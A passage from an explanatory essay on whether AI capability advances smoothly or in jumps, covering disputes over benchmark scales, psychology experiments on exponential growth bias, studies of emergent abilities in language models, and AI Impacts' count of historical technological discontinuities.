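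His engines show even slower progress, since 20% a decade means a doubling time of 38 years. When owners gave up their horses also depended on prices, roads and the invention of the tractor, so that date differs from the date when engines became better. Owners wanted working horses mainly for their pulling power, and many of them reached the point of switching within a few years of one another. This is like a test whose tasks are all about equally hard. A job made up of many different tasks would probably shift to machines more gradually, because machines would overtake people at some tasks years before others.

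### The dispute over the vertical axis

So far, "steady" has meant steady in log-odds or in Elo points. Gregory Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no available measure is the true scale of ability. Calling a new model a big leap, or progress exponential, requires a scale on which each unit is the same amount of improvement, as each degree Celsius is the same rise in temperature. A test can show that one person is better at maths than another, but a score of six out of ten doesn't mean someone is 50% better than a person who scored four.

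An earlier post, *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem*, makes the same point about FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems. A model that solves half of them is probably better at mathematics than one that solves a third, but the scores show little beyond that ranking.

In the ARC-AGI-3 record, whether progress sped up or slowed down depends on the choice of curve. The logistic curve is a convention, and statisticians often use the cumulative normal curve instead, which has a very similar shape. Between the first interval in the table and the second, the same three scores give a pace that falls by about a tenth on the logistic scale but rises by about a fifth on the normal scale. Nobody has independent evidence that either scale is the correct one for this test.

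An analyst who is free to stretch the vertical axis can turn any rising series into a straight line, for example by labelling each level with the date when a model first reached it. A claim that progress is smooth is therefore informative only if the scale was fixed before anyone looked at the result, or if one scale straightens several independent series.

Lewis applies this to the two measures that come up most in arguments about AI progress. Without the assumption that every benchmark follows an S-curve of the same basic shape, the data behind the Epoch Capabilities Index would still rank the models but would not determine how far apart they are. He accepts that replacing one plausible curve with another would change only the details of the familiar graph. He is more worried that the benchmarks change along with the models.

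Lewis calculates that benchmarks released since the start of 2024 have about 1.5 times the discrimination of older ones. In the notation above, a has risen along with r. Epoch's method is meant to separate the two, but it can do so only by relying on the assumed curve. If the separation is imperfect, some of the acceleration since 2024 may come from the newer tests' higher discrimination. Lewis suspects the same of METR's time horizon, where models moved from a set of very short tasks to a set of longer ones at about the time the trend steepened. If he is right, the two measures share a distortion, so they don't confirm each other. His explanation also fits the one measure on which Epoch found no acceleration, a single test with low discrimination. He calls the evidence far from conclusive.

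Lewis's objection to treating the time horizon itself as capability is harder to dismiss. He finds that each doubling of the horizon corresponds to about six percentage points on METR's tasks, so a nearly straight line in raw scores becomes an exponential in minutes. In the figures he uses, which are slightly lower than METR's January ones, Claude Opus 4.5 has a horizon of 293 minutes and Opus 4.6 has 719. If capability were proportional to minutes, the gain between those two consecutive models would exceed everything AI had achieved up to Opus 4.5, which few people believe. Lewis suggests that the exponential may arise because the time a person needs for a task grows exponentially as the task gets harder for them, so a modest gain in ability produces a large increase in the time horizon.

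The sampling explanation assumes that capability grows exponentially. On Lewis's account, that is true of task length in minutes and perhaps of nothing else. The explanation is safer as a claim about a specific measure, such as METR's horizon, whether or not that measure reflects intelligence in general.

Thresholds, by contrast, don't depend on the scale. Stretching the vertical axis changes the distances between levels but not their order, so it can't change the date when a model first completes a 32-step attack or a program first beats a grandmaster. Any abrupt practical effects of crossing a threshold are therefore equally real on every scale. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* recommends tracking such milestones directly, along with real quantities such as how widely people use AI and what they will pay for it. Lewis gives similar advice and prefers economic measures, though he warns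 that they lag behind the technology and that many things besides capability affect them.

He also gives an example from software engineering. AI coding agents have changed how programmers work, and some have told him they no longer write code by hand. Yet the time horizon stayed on its trend as this happened. He raises the possibility that earlier models were already good enough, and that the tools built around them and users' habits took time to catch up. If so, programmers' work changed suddenly some time after the models crossed the threshold that made the change possible.

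## Experiments on how people perceive growth

Part of the sampling explanation is that observers expect too little growth between one measurement and the next. Psychologists have tested this since the 1970s with number series, graphs and epidemics. They call the tendency to underestimate exponential growth *exponential growth bias*.

In *Misperception of Exponential Growth* (1975), Wagenaar and Sagaria gave participants the numbers 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148 for the years 1970 to 1974 and asked what the figure would be in 1979. Each number is about 2.7 times the one before, so the correct answer is about 22,000. Teichman and Zamir (2022) report that 90% of the participants gave less than half the correct answer, and two-thirds gave less than a tenth.

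A simple formula describes these mistakes. If a series grows by a factor g at each step, people continue it as though the factor were

α × g^β.

A person with no bias would have α = 1 and β = 1. *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data points* (Wagenaar and Timmers, 1978) reported that in earlier experiments α was usually 1 or slightly more, while β was usually below 0.2. With α at 1 and β at 0.2, a true factor of 2.7 shrinks to 1.2, and the forecast for 1979 comes to about 400. So people expect some compounding, but at far too low a rate. Asking them to forecast one year at a time didn't help, because they applied the same low factor every year.

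In *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*, Timmers and Wagenaar found that people made considerably smaller errors with decreasing series than with increasing ones, in both tables and graphs. Many growing quantities can be restated as shrinking ones. For example, a rising number of people per square kilometre is also a shrinking area per person.

### Three, five or seven observations

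The 1978 experiment comes closest to the sampling question, because it varied the number of observations while the growth stayed the same. Wagenaar and Timmers tested 128 psychology students at the University of Leiden. Some saw three numbers (3, 20, 148), some five (3, 7, 20, 55, 148) and others seven (3, 5, 10, 20, 39, 76, 148). They had 20 seconds to estimate how high the series would go over another period of the same length if nothing held it back. Each student solved four such problems, with different growth rates, mixed with twelve other series.

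Two theories made opposite predictions about how extra data points would affect people's forecasts. If people mentally draw the simplest smooth curve (a polynomial) through all the points, extra points should raise their forecasts, from 737 with three points to 4,035 with seven. If they instead judge the pace of growth from the first few differences between points, extra points should lower their forecasts, because the first difference is 17 in the three-point series and only 2 in the seven-point series.

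Forecasts fell as the number of points rose. In the main comparison, students who saw three points gave forecasts about three times as high as those who saw seven, and so came closer to the truth. The table gives typical forecasts for the series ending in 148, calculated from the curves that Wagenaar and Timmers fitted to their results. The correct answer is about 8,100.

| Observations shown | Typical forecast | Correct answer ÷ forecast | Next observation ÷ forecast for it |
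|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 780 | 10 | 3.2 |
| 5 | 440 | 19 | 2.1 |
| 7 | 320 | 26 | 1.7 |

Students who saw fewer observations were more willing to name a large number, but they were no more sensitive to growth. β was close to zero in all three cases, and even the best forecasts were ten times too low. The errors were far worse for the fastest-growing series, which ended at 2,981. For students who saw three points of that series, the fitted curve gives a typical forecast of about 12,600, while the correct answer was 1.8 million.

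The evidence for an effect of the number of observations comes from groups of only 16 to 21 students, and the main comparison only just reached statistical significance. The effect was clearer when Wagenaar and Timmers pooled all seven groups. Their other study, *The pond-and-duckweed problem* (1979), showed growth as duckweed spreading over a pond instead of as numbers. Wagenaar and Timmers report that more data points led to worse extrapolations with non-numerical displays too.

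These results don't rule out the idea that frequent measurement prevents surprise, though they appear to contradict it, because every group had to forecast equally far ahead. Someone who checks AI progress more often makes shorter forecasts and starts each one from the latest true figure. The last column of the table shows the estimated effect of this, calculated by spreading each group's total shortfall evenly over the steps between observations. The next observation would be 3.2 times the forecast for someone who had seen three points, but only 1.7 times for someone who had seen seven. The students never forecast the next value, so these figures are calculated rather than measured, and they rely on the earlier finding that people apply the same factor at each step.

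Checking a series more often therefore probably makes each surprise smaller, even though it gives people a worse idea of the series' long-term direction.

### How a low forecast produces a jump

The formula can also be used to calculate how much a steady AI trend would surprise an observer. If a capability has grown by a factor g since the last measurement and the observer expected g^β, the actual level is g^(1−β) times the forecast. With β at 0.2 and a doubling time of four months, that is 1.15 times the forecast after one month, 2.3 times after six months and 28 times after two years. All three measurements lie exactly on the trend, but each looks like a jump to this observer.

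This observer underestimates the growth rate, so halving the time between measurements only about halves the error. Unlike straight-line forecasts, this observer's forecasts are therefore noticeably too low even with monthly measurements. If this account is right, even people who follow AI closely would keep finding new models somewhat better than they expected.

These figures extrapolate the formula beyond the data. The Leiden series grew by a factor of about two or more from one observation to the next, and the experiment did not test growth as slow as 19% a month.

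### Doubling times and intermediate steps

The coronavirus pandemic prompted experiments on how to correct the bias. *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases* (Schonger and Sele, 2020) tested 459 students at Swiss universities in March 2020, none of them in science or engineering. The students read about a country with 974 infections. Some learned that cases were growing by 26% a day and others that they were doubling every three days, which is the same rate. Some then estimated how many people would be infected in 30 days, and others how long it would take to reach a million infections. They were asked not to use calculators.

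| Wording | Median forecast of cases (correct: about 1 million) | Share who underestimated growth | Median forecast of time (correct: 30 days) | Share who underestimated growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grows by 26% a day | 15,000 | 90% | 30 days | 42% |
| Doubles every 3 days | 256,000 | 67% | 30 days | 21% |

Giving the doubling time raised the median forecast of cases 17-fold, but that forecast was still only a quarter of the correct figure. Asking how many days cases would take to reach a million, instead of how many cases there would be, helped even more. The median answer of exactly 30 days was probably not just luck, because the students also did well with a slower epidemic that took 80 days to reach a million. Their median answers for that one were 90 days with the growth rate and 80 with the doubling time.

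METR already reports AI progress as a doubling time, which is the easier wording. The other result suggests asking when AI will reach a given level instead of how good it will be on a given date. If a two-hour time horizon doubles every four months, it reaches 16 hours after three doublings, or one year. Counting three doublings is easier than compounding 19% monthly growth over twelve months.

Breaking a forecast into steps can also help. In *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, Lammers, Crusius and Gast (2020) told American participants the current number of infections and that it was doubling every three days. One group estimated the number 15 days ahead directly. The other first made four intermediate estimates, three days apart, and its final estimates were about 2.7 times as high. This is a large effect, but the comparison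 doesn't show how close either group came to the correct 32-fold growth.

Forecasting year by year made no difference in the 1970s, when participants had to infer the growth rate from a row of numbers and carried the same mistake through every year. Steps may have helped in the later study because Lammers and colleagues told participants the doubling time and made each step exactly one doubling long. If so, frequent AI releases will help an observer who knows the doubling time more than one who has only a list of scores.

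The bias also affects how people see the past. In another of the three studies by Lammers and colleagues, participants estimated the number of known cases on each of the previous five days. They guessed too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, so they underestimated the growth over that period by 45.7%. In a further study, a three-sentence warning about this mistake partly corrected it. But Schonger and Sele describe the evidence on teaching people about exponential growth as mixed, and students in their sample who knew about the bias still drastically underestimated growth.

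### Linear and logarithmic graphs

A logarithmic axis turns exponential growth into a straight line, which people are good at extending. Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2022), in *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs*, asked 521 people to continue the trends in scatterplots. Participants extended linear trends accurately but underestimated exponential growth when the data were noisy. The error was smaller on a logarithmic axis and among people who knew more mathematics. *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth*, a study of 122 people who each judged 20 graphs during the pandemic, also found the largest underestimates on linear axes.

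The largest of these experiments on prediction seems to show the opposite. In *The scale of COVID‐19 graphs affects understanding, attitudes, and policy preferences*, Romano, Sotis and colleagues (2020) showed 2,074 Americans the number of coronavirus deaths in the United States on either a linear or a logarithmic scale. They then asked in which of two successive six-day periods deaths had increased more. In the linear group, 84% answered correctly, compared with 41% in the logarithmic group. For an invented disease, the figures were 92% and 10%. When the groups predicted the number of deaths a week ahead, 41% of the linear group's predictions were in the accurate range, compared with 30% of the logarithmic group's. The logarithmic group tended to predict too many deaths.

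Those results don't show that linear graphs are better for judging exponential growth. The comprehension questions were about the absolute number of deaths, and a logarithmic axis shrinks absolute differences near the top of the graph. The researchers judged the accuracy of predictions against a statistical model that extends the latest trend in a straight line. The model forecast 55,791 deaths for 25 April and the actual number was 54,256, so a straight line was about right that week, and someone with exponential growth bias would have predicted well.

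Logarithmic and linear scales can therefore both mislead. *The exponential growth bias in graphs* reaches the same conclusion from an experiment with people trained in the humanities and in formal sciences. On a logarithmic graph of time horizons, a reader can see whether a new model is on the trend, but may overlook that the rise from 8 hours to 16 adds far more task time than the rise from 1 hour to 2. On a linear graph, the added hours are obvious, but the latest model on a steady trend will look like a break from it.

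It is less clear that the choice of axis changes people's policy preferences. Romano and colleagues found some differences, and they report that Ryan and Evers found an effect a week later. But *Logarithmic versus Linear Visualizations of COVID-19 Cases Do Not Affect Citizens’ Support* describes a survey of 2,500 Canadians in which the scale made no difference to support for confinement.

### From the laboratory to AI

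None of these experiments asked participants to judge AI progress. Most participants were students or paid online volunteers. *Intuition and exponential growth*, which uses the same data as the Swiss study, gives a median age of 23 for its participants. AI specialists have more practice with trends and usually plot them on logarithmic axes, but this may only partly protect them from the bias. Lammers and colleagues cite earlier research that found the bias even among mathematically sophisticated people and when participants were paid for accuracy. Experts' forecasts of AI progress have also often been too low, though misjudged compounding is only one possible reason.

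The laboratory series also grew unusually fast. In METR's figures for 2025, the time horizon grew by a factor of 1.5 to 2.0 from one model to the next. The slowest series in Leiden grew by a factor of 1.95 between observations in its seven-point version and 7.4 in its three-point version. The bias should therefore cause smaller surprises between successive AI releases than in most of the experiments, unless an observer skips several models.

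A more basic difference is that the Leiden students were told to assume that nothing would hold the growth back, so a low forecast was a mistake. Nobody can guarantee that about AI, and many things that grow exponentially for a while later slow down, as coronavirus deaths did in April 2020. Someone surprised by a new model may have misjudged compounding, or may have reasonably expected a slowdown that didn't come.

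## Experiments that fill in the missing model sizes

Nobody can go back in time and add a missing model to the record of AI releases. But when researchers plot capability against model size or training time instead of release date, they can fill gaps by training models of the missing sizes or testing a model more often during training. Since 2022, several groups have done this to check whether reported jumps still appear under closer measurement.

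### The 2022 reports

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. They collected dozens of examples in which models across a wide range of sizes did no better than chance and a larger one did clearly better. Versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 with fewer than 13 billion parameters could hardly add or subtract three-digit numbers, and Google's LaMDA needed 68 billion. Wei and colleagues concluded that nobody could have predicted these abilities by extrapolating from smaller models.

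Their definition puts no limit on the gap between the smaller and the larger model. One of their main examples is Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 did no better than chance on it, even with 175 billion parameters, and its developers suspected a flaw in the model's basic design. Google's PaLM then succeeded with 540 billion parameters and no major design change, but the next smaller PaLM had only 62 billion.

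PaLM came in three sizes (8, 62 and 540 billion parameters), each about eight or nine times as large as the one before. *Transcending Scaling Laws with 0.1% Extra Compute* (2022) lists tasks on which PaLM's performance is nearly flat across the two smaller sizes and then "suddenly unlocks at 540B". Three points are too few to tell whether the improvement began at 70 billion parameters or at 500 billion. Even if the third score lies above a line extended through the first two, the improvement may have been gradual, because any smooth curve that bends upward would also end above that line.

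The jumps also largely disappeared when scores were averaged across tasks. Google Research's *Pathways Language Model (PaLM)* reports that the average score on 58 tasks from BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tests, rose roughly in a straight line against the logarithm of scale.

Wei and colleagues recognized that scoring might be partly responsible for the jumps. If a test gives credit only for a perfect answer, the score can stay flat while a model's answers get closer to correct. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they also measured the *loss*, which is lower when a model assigns more probability to the correct answer. The loss improved even among small models whose scores were still close to chance. They considered scoring an incomplete explanation, because jumps also appeared on classification tasks, where partial credit isn't an issue.

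### All-or-nothing scores

In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, developed the point about scoring into a theory with testable predictions. Language models write in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. Suppose that the loss per token falls smoothly as the number of parameters N grows:

loss = (c/N)^a,

where c and a are positive constants. The probability of getting one token right is then p = e^(−loss). If a test requires all L tokens of an answer to be right, the expected score is p^L, as with the steps of the simulated network attack. The average number of wrong tokens is L × (1 − p), which changes in direct proportion to p.

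The table shows the results of these formulas for an invented family of models with PaLM's three sizes and two sizes in between. Answers are ten tokens long, a is 0.5 and c is 5.12 billion.

| Parameters | Chance of getting one token right | Average wrong tokens out of 10 | Answers with all 10 right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 45% | 5.5 | 0.03% |
| 22 billion | 62% | 3.8 | 0.8% |
| 62 billion | 75% | 2.5 | 5.6% |
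| 180 billion | 84% | 1.6 | 19% |
| 540 billion | 91% | 0.9 | 38% |

With only the three PaLM sizes plotted on a logarithmic scale, extending a line through the first two exact-match scores gives about 12% for the largest model, which actually scores 38%. Adding the missing sizes splits the last rise into two smaller ones, but the curve still bends upward. The bend disappears when we count wrong tokens instead. In this example, the scoring rule creates the acceleration, and the wide gaps between sizes make it look like a single jump.

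Schaeffer and colleagues tested the theory on four GPT-3 models with 350 million to 175 billion parameters. They asked the models to multiply two-digit numbers and to add four-digit numbers. When they gave credit only for a fully correct answer, performance on longer answers rose sharply at the largest size. They then scored the same outputs by *token edit distance*, the number of tokens one must add, delete or change to correct an answer. On that measure, performance improved smoothly with model size.

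The next test kept the strict scoring but added many more questions. All four models, including the smallest, scored above chance. The success rate fell roughly geometrically with the length of the answer, as the theory predicts. With fewer questions, most of those small success rates would have been recorded as zero.

This experiment filled in missing scores but did not add any model sizes. The two largest GPT-3 models available for testing had 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters, a 26-fold difference. A smooth-looking curve through four points is consistent with gradual improvement, but a more abrupt change could have occurred between those two sizes.

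The evidence for other model families came mainly from published BIG-Bench results. More than 92% of the emergent abilities on a hand-made list appeared under two scoring rules. One required an exact match with the correct text, and the other gave credit only if the model assigned its highest probability to the correct option. That percentage would be weaker evidence if BIG-Bench used those two rules for most of its tasks anyway. In a more direct test, the jumps LaMDA had shown under the second rule disappeared when the same tasks were scored by the probability the model gave to each option.

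They also used an existing emergence score, which divides the total rise by the typical change between neighbouring sizes (the square root of the median squared change). This score needs at least four sizes to work. With three, as in the PaLM family, a perfectly steady rise scores 2 and a rise that occurs entirely in one of the two gaps scores 1.4, so the score would rank steady progress as more emergent than a jump.

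Finally, Schaeffer and colleagues trained image models, whose sizes they could choose. In one family of small networks that recognised handwritten digits, accuracy rose along an S-curve as the networks grew. When they gave credit only for classifying a whole set of digits correctly, a sharp jump appeared, especially if they left out some of the sizes. Larger networks that compressed and reconstructed photographs made steadily smaller errors, but the number of photographs with an error below a chosen cutoff rose abruptly. A third family, trained on handwritten characters from many alphabets, showed a jump when it was scored on classifying several characters in a row correctly.

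These experiments show that scoring and sparse sampling can produce a jump, but not that they produced every reported jump. Schaeffer and colleagues state that language models may still have emergent abilities, and Quanta Magazine reports that other scientists thought the work did not fully dispel the idea of emergence.

### Success rates of one in 100,000

In *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023) kept the strict scoring but measured success rates much more finely. Their method, PassUntil, makes a model answer the same question repeatedly until it has passed once or twice, up to about 100,000 attempts. The estimated success rate is the number of passes divided by the number of attempts, so a model that passes once in 20,000 attempts scores 0.005% instead of zero.

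They trained two series of models with 30 million to 2.4 billion parameters. If the loss falls as a power of size and a strong enough model would always succeed, the success rate P should follow

P = e^(−kN^(−a)), so that ln(−ln P) = ln k − a × ln N.

Plotting ln(−ln P) against ln N should give a straight line. Hu and colleagues fitted this line to results from models with up to 1.5 billion parameters and used it to forecast the performance of the 2.4-billion-parameter model.

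Their best forecast was for a set of programming problems, where they predicted a success rate of 5.987% and the actual rate was 5.990%. Other forecasts were less accurate. On a task of guessing films from emoji, which researchers had often cited as an emergent ability, the same method predicted 0.31% and the actual rate was 0.26%. That forecast was 19% too high, but it was still useful because an ordinary test of 100 questions would usually have given a score of zero.

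However, some tasks improved faster than this law predicts. Hu and colleagues tested eight tasks in which a model had to pick up an unusual pattern from four examples. On five of them, the line bent gradually, with no step, and each further increase in size helped more than the law predicted. The other three had too few usable points, because the smallest models never succeeded even in 100,000 attempts.

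Hu and colleagues proved that needing several steps to go right could not cause this if each step follows the law. Large gains on the easy steps help small models early on, but the hardest step eventually limits overall success, so on their scale improvement slows down relative to the law. They suggest instead that a model can contain two mechanisms for the same task, one that works slightly at small sizes and another that starts out worse but improves faster. Success would follow the first mechanism until the second overtook it. A curve based on this idea fitted their data better than the simple law, but they describe their test of it as superficial. Each task also had only 20 questions.

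If the two-mechanism explanation is right, precise measurements of small models won't always be enough for a good forecast, because an analyst could measure the first mechanism perfectly and still miss the second. PassUntil also works only where random guessing almost never succeeds, so it can't settle the disputes about multiple-choice tests. The largest model in the PassUntil study was less than one two-hundredth the size of the largest PaLM model.

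### Changes within a training run

A model learns through many small updates, called *training steps*. Developers save copies of the model along the way, called *checkpoints*, and researchers can test these in order. This avoids comparing separately trained models, and researchers can measure at much smaller intervals than the eightfold or ninefold jumps between PaLM's model sizes.

One well-studied change involves *attention heads*, the components that select which earlier tokens a model uses to predict the next one. Two heads in different layers can learn to find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy the token that followed it. The head that does the copying is called an *induction head*, and it helps the model continue a pattern from earlier in the text. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) describes these heads forming abruptly during training. The abrupt change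 did not coincide with any planned adjustment to the training settings, and it developed in the same way when some small models were trained on different data.

*What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) reports a similar change in a small model. The model's accuracy reached 99.99%, and its loss fell suddenly to almost zero as its induction heads formed. Since loss also falls with partial improvement, an all-or-nothing score can't explain the sudden drop.

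A sudden jump can still be predictable. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) found in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* that, in a simplified model, the time until an induction head appears grows with the square of the input length, so doubling the length roughly quadruples the time.

In *grokking*, a network's performance on new examples rises sharply long after it has learned to do well on its training examples. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out how small networks learned a type of addition in which numbers wrap around, as on a clock. The networks first memorised the examples, then gradually built a general method, and finally removed the memorised answers. The general method was developing before performance on new examples improved. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026),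 a review of research into how models work internally, also notes that behaviour can change suddenly while the mechanism behind it develops gradually.

The best evidence for sudden changes in ordinary language models comes from *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026). They studied Pythia, a family of models with public checkpoints, in five sizes from 14 to 410 million parameters. Each size had ten versions, trained from different *random seeds*, which here set the starting values of the parameters. After the first few hundred steps, the checkpoints were 1,000 steps apart in a run of 143,000.

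One task was to continue a repeated sequence of numbers. The probability a model gave the correct next token stayed very small, then jumped between two neighbouring checkpoints. The jump came at different times in different versions, and some of the smaller models never learned the task. All ten versions of the 160-million and 410-million-parameter models learned it, and larger models learned it earlier on average.

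Baherwani and colleagues then copied attention patterns from the checkpoint just after a jump into the one just before it. Changing as few as 16 heads recovered most of the missing performance. This is strong evidence that learning those patterns had been the obstacle, and that the jump reflected a real change inside the model. The probability may still have risen smoothly over a few hundred steps, since nobody tested the model between the two checkpoints, but they are only 1,000 steps apart, or 0.7% of the run.

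How sudden a change looks also depends on the horizontal axis. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) reports that a Pythia model with a billion parameters went from near-chance accuracy to more than 90% on a grammar test between 128 million and 4 billion tokens of training. The last checkpoint in the study was at 286 billion tokens, so on a linear axis the improvement takes up only 1.4% of the width and looks almost vertical. On a logarithmic axis starting at 128 million tokens, it takes up nearly half the width, because the amount of text grew 31-fold.

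Individual jumps can also disappear in a model's overall loss, which combines many skills learned at different times. If a test gives equal weight to 100 skills and a model learns each one instantly but at a different time, its total score rises by only one percentage point at a time. In *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025) trained a model to add three-digit numbers and separated its loss into parts. Grouping examples whose loss changed at similar times showed when the model learned each digit position. Separating the changes further, by the direction in which the model's parameters moved, also showed when it learned to carry a digit.

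### Models of one size that succeed or fail

Random variation between training runs also affects comparisons of model size. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small models on sums with numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. They trained 200 models at each size, identical except for the random seed. At many sizes, the models fell into two groups, one that handled the longer sums well and one that handled them badly.

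As the models got larger, the most common score jumped at a certain size, but the average rose much more gradually. The share of models that scored above 20% also rose mostly gradually. Because models of the same size got different scores, researchers who train only one per size can easily mistake a gradual change in the odds of a high score for a threshold.

The invented example below shows this for five sizes. A model that learns the task scores 90%, and one that doesn't scores zero.

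| Size | Chance of learning the task | Average over many models | Laboratory A's only model | Laboratory B's only model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 9% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 30% | 27% | 0% | 90% |
| 3 | 50% | 45% | 90% | 0% |
| 4 | 70% | 63% | 90% | 90% |
| 5 | 90% | 81% | 90% | 90% |

Laboratory A would report an ability that emerges at size 3, and Laboratory B would report an erratic one. If many laboratories each trained one model per size, 57% of them would see a single clean jump, though at different sizes, and 41% would see the score fall at least once from one size to the next. They would need to train several models at each size. Training more sizes would not help, because each new result would also depend on luck.

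Averaging over seeds can also mislead in the opposite direction, by making sudden learning look gradual. Suppose ten versions of a model each learn a task instantly, the first after 10,000 training steps, the second after 20,000, and so on. The group's average score does rise steadily, by ten points every 10,000 steps, but each version jumps from 0% to 100%.

Zhao and colleagues checked whether strict scoring had created their two groups. They replaced it with a continuous measure based on the model's worst error in each answer, and the groups remained. This contradicts the broad claim that jumps vanish under continuous measures, at least for these tasks.

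Some changes in the odds of success were also abrupt. Successful models became possible only when the network reached three layers, or two attention heads per layer. The researchers interpret this as the minimum capacity for the task. There are few intermediate sizes to test at that point, because a network can't have a fractional number of layers. But most models still failed at sizes just above the minimum, so the size at which a typical model first succeeded was a poor guide to the smallest size at which any model could.

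For larger models, 80 full training runs would have cost too much. The researchers made 80 copies of a trained language model with 0.5 billion parameters, randomly reset the last layers of each, and trained them further on news text mixed with multiple-choice questions. When questions made up 5% of the mixture, most copies scored close to zero because they did not give valid answers. At 10%, one group still scored near zero, while another scored at least 25%, the level of random guessing among four options. Above 20%, all copies scored around 25% or higher. A model with 1.5 billion parameters consistently reached that level with only 10% questions.

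Much of this improvement came from learning to answer in the required format, so the jump is weak evidence of what the models know. A single skill like this could still raise scores on many questions at once.

Baherwani and colleagues' results support the view that random variation matters, and show that it also affects when in training a model learns a skill. In both studies, larger models usually succeeded more reliably, so chance probably matters most for skills that a model is only just able to learn. Nobody has trained dozens of copies of a leading commercial model to see how much chance still matters at that scale.

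### Size, training time and the calendar

Sparse sampling, strict scoring and short tests explain some of the jumps reported between model sizes, but not all the abrupt changes during training. The evidence better supports the view that individual skills can appear suddenly, with timing that depends partly on chance, while scores that combine many skills improve smoothly. This helps explain how PaLM's average performance could follow a steady trend while its performance on particular tasks jumped.

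Even if an ability improves smoothly with model size, AI capability can still jump from one year to the next. Researchers studying the effect of size keep the data, design and training method as similar as they can, but developers change all of these between releases, and a better method can make an ability available at a much smaller size. Wei and colleagues list 14 BIG-Bench tasks on which the 62-billion-parameter PaLM did better than chance but GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, and LaMDA, with 137 billion, did not. They suggest better training data and differences in design as possible reasons. A curve fitted to the GPT-3 or LaMDA models alone would not have predicted PaLM's results.

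Even if an ability depended only on model size, how fast it improved over time would depend on how quickly developers built larger models. If an ability improves smoothly over a tenfold increase in size, and the largest models grow fourfold a year, the improvement takes about 20 months. If a developer instead goes directly to a model ten times as large, the whole improvement arrives in one release.

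A jump during training is also different from a jump between releases. The public usually sees only the finished model, which has the ability no matter when or how suddenly it learned it. The timing matters more to a developer that tests for dangerous abilities during training. *Understanding AI from the Inside* warns that if abilities can appear after a little more training, tests on earlier checkpoints offer limited assurance about the final model.

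## Jumps in the history of technology

Records of ships, explosives and computer chess go back much further than records of language models, so they offer more chances to see whether technology advances in jumps. AI Impacts made the main attempt to count such jumps by a single method. According to its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, the group collected around ninety suggestions of possible sudden changes, then investigated 38 trends in about 21 areas.

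### Measuring a jump in years

AI Impacts measures a discontinuity by how early the new level arrived:

discontinuity = (new level − last level) ÷ past rate − years since the last data point.

In AI Impacts' example, progress had averaged two units a year, and the last data point, from five years ago, was 600 units. A new development now reaches 800. The gain of 200 units equals 100 years of progress at the old rate, but it took five years, so the discontinuity is 95 years.

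Subtracting the elapsed years prevents a long gap from counting as a jump. If the trend had continued, it would have reached 610 units after five years or 700 after fifty, and the discontinuity would be zero in both cases.

This protection depends on using the right kind of trend. For exponential growth, an analyst should multiply the number of doublings by the old doubling time, then subtract the elapsed years. Suppose a capability doubles every four months, but someone measures its progress in units per year and takes the rate from the previous interval. Each interval's gain is g times the one before, where g is the growth factor per interval, so the formula gives (g − 1) × d for an interval of length d. The result is about six days with monthly measurements, seven years with yearly ones, and 126 years with measurements every two years, although the growth rate never changed.

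AI Impacts calls a discontinuity moderate if it is between 10 and 100 years and large if it is at least 100. The group also judged whether each one was *robust*, meaning the past trend was clear enough that the new point fell well outside any plausible continuation of it.

### The count

Of the 38 trends, 20 had at least one discontinuity of ten years or more. There were 88 such discontinuities, of which 39 were large, and 14 of those were also robust. These 14 came from ten events, because one event can cause discontinuities in several trends. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes each event.

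| Event | Measure | Years early |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser | Height of structures | Over 1,000 |
| The steamship Great Eastern | Ship size | About 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph cable | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph cable | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun (a German gun of the First World War) | Altitude | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight | Speed of a military payload | 351 |
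| George Washington Bridge | Length of span | Over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons | Energy per weight of explosive | About 7,000 |
| First intercontinental missile | Speed of a military payload | About 500 |
| The superconductor YBa₂Cu₃O₇ | Highest working temperature | 140 |

Twelve trends, or 32%, contained a large and robust discontinuity. AI Impacts treats this as a loose upper limit for technology in general, because it chose trends that seemed likely to contain jumps. On average, 1.4% of the data points in a trend were large, robust discontinuities. That percentage depends on how often people kept records, since a trend with the same jump but twice as many data points would have half the percentage. These jumps accounted for an average of 14% of a trend's total progress, a measure that is less sensitive to record-keeping.

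The number of years a jump is ahead of trend depends heavily on the assumed curve, even when the jump is obvious. Grace writes that explosives went from about 0.5 to 2 times the effectiveness of TNT over roughly a thousand years, and that the first nuclear weapons then reached about 4,500. By those rounded figures, nuclear weapons arrived about 5,600 years early on an exponential trend and 3 million years early on a linear one. The jump remains under any reasonable choice of curve, but most of the 88 discontinuities were much less clear.

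### Curves and gaps in the data

The number of discontinuities found in a technology's history can depend on the trend assumed for its progress. AI Impacts examined record ship size in the Royal Navy between 1637 and 1876, measured by tonnage and by displacement. When it treated progress as linear or exponential, it found eleven discontinuities of 10 to 100 years in tonnage and six in displacement. With a *hyperbolic* trend, it found none. In hyperbolic growth the doubling time keeps shrinking, so the curve approaches infinity at a fixed date, which for these ships was in the late 1860s.

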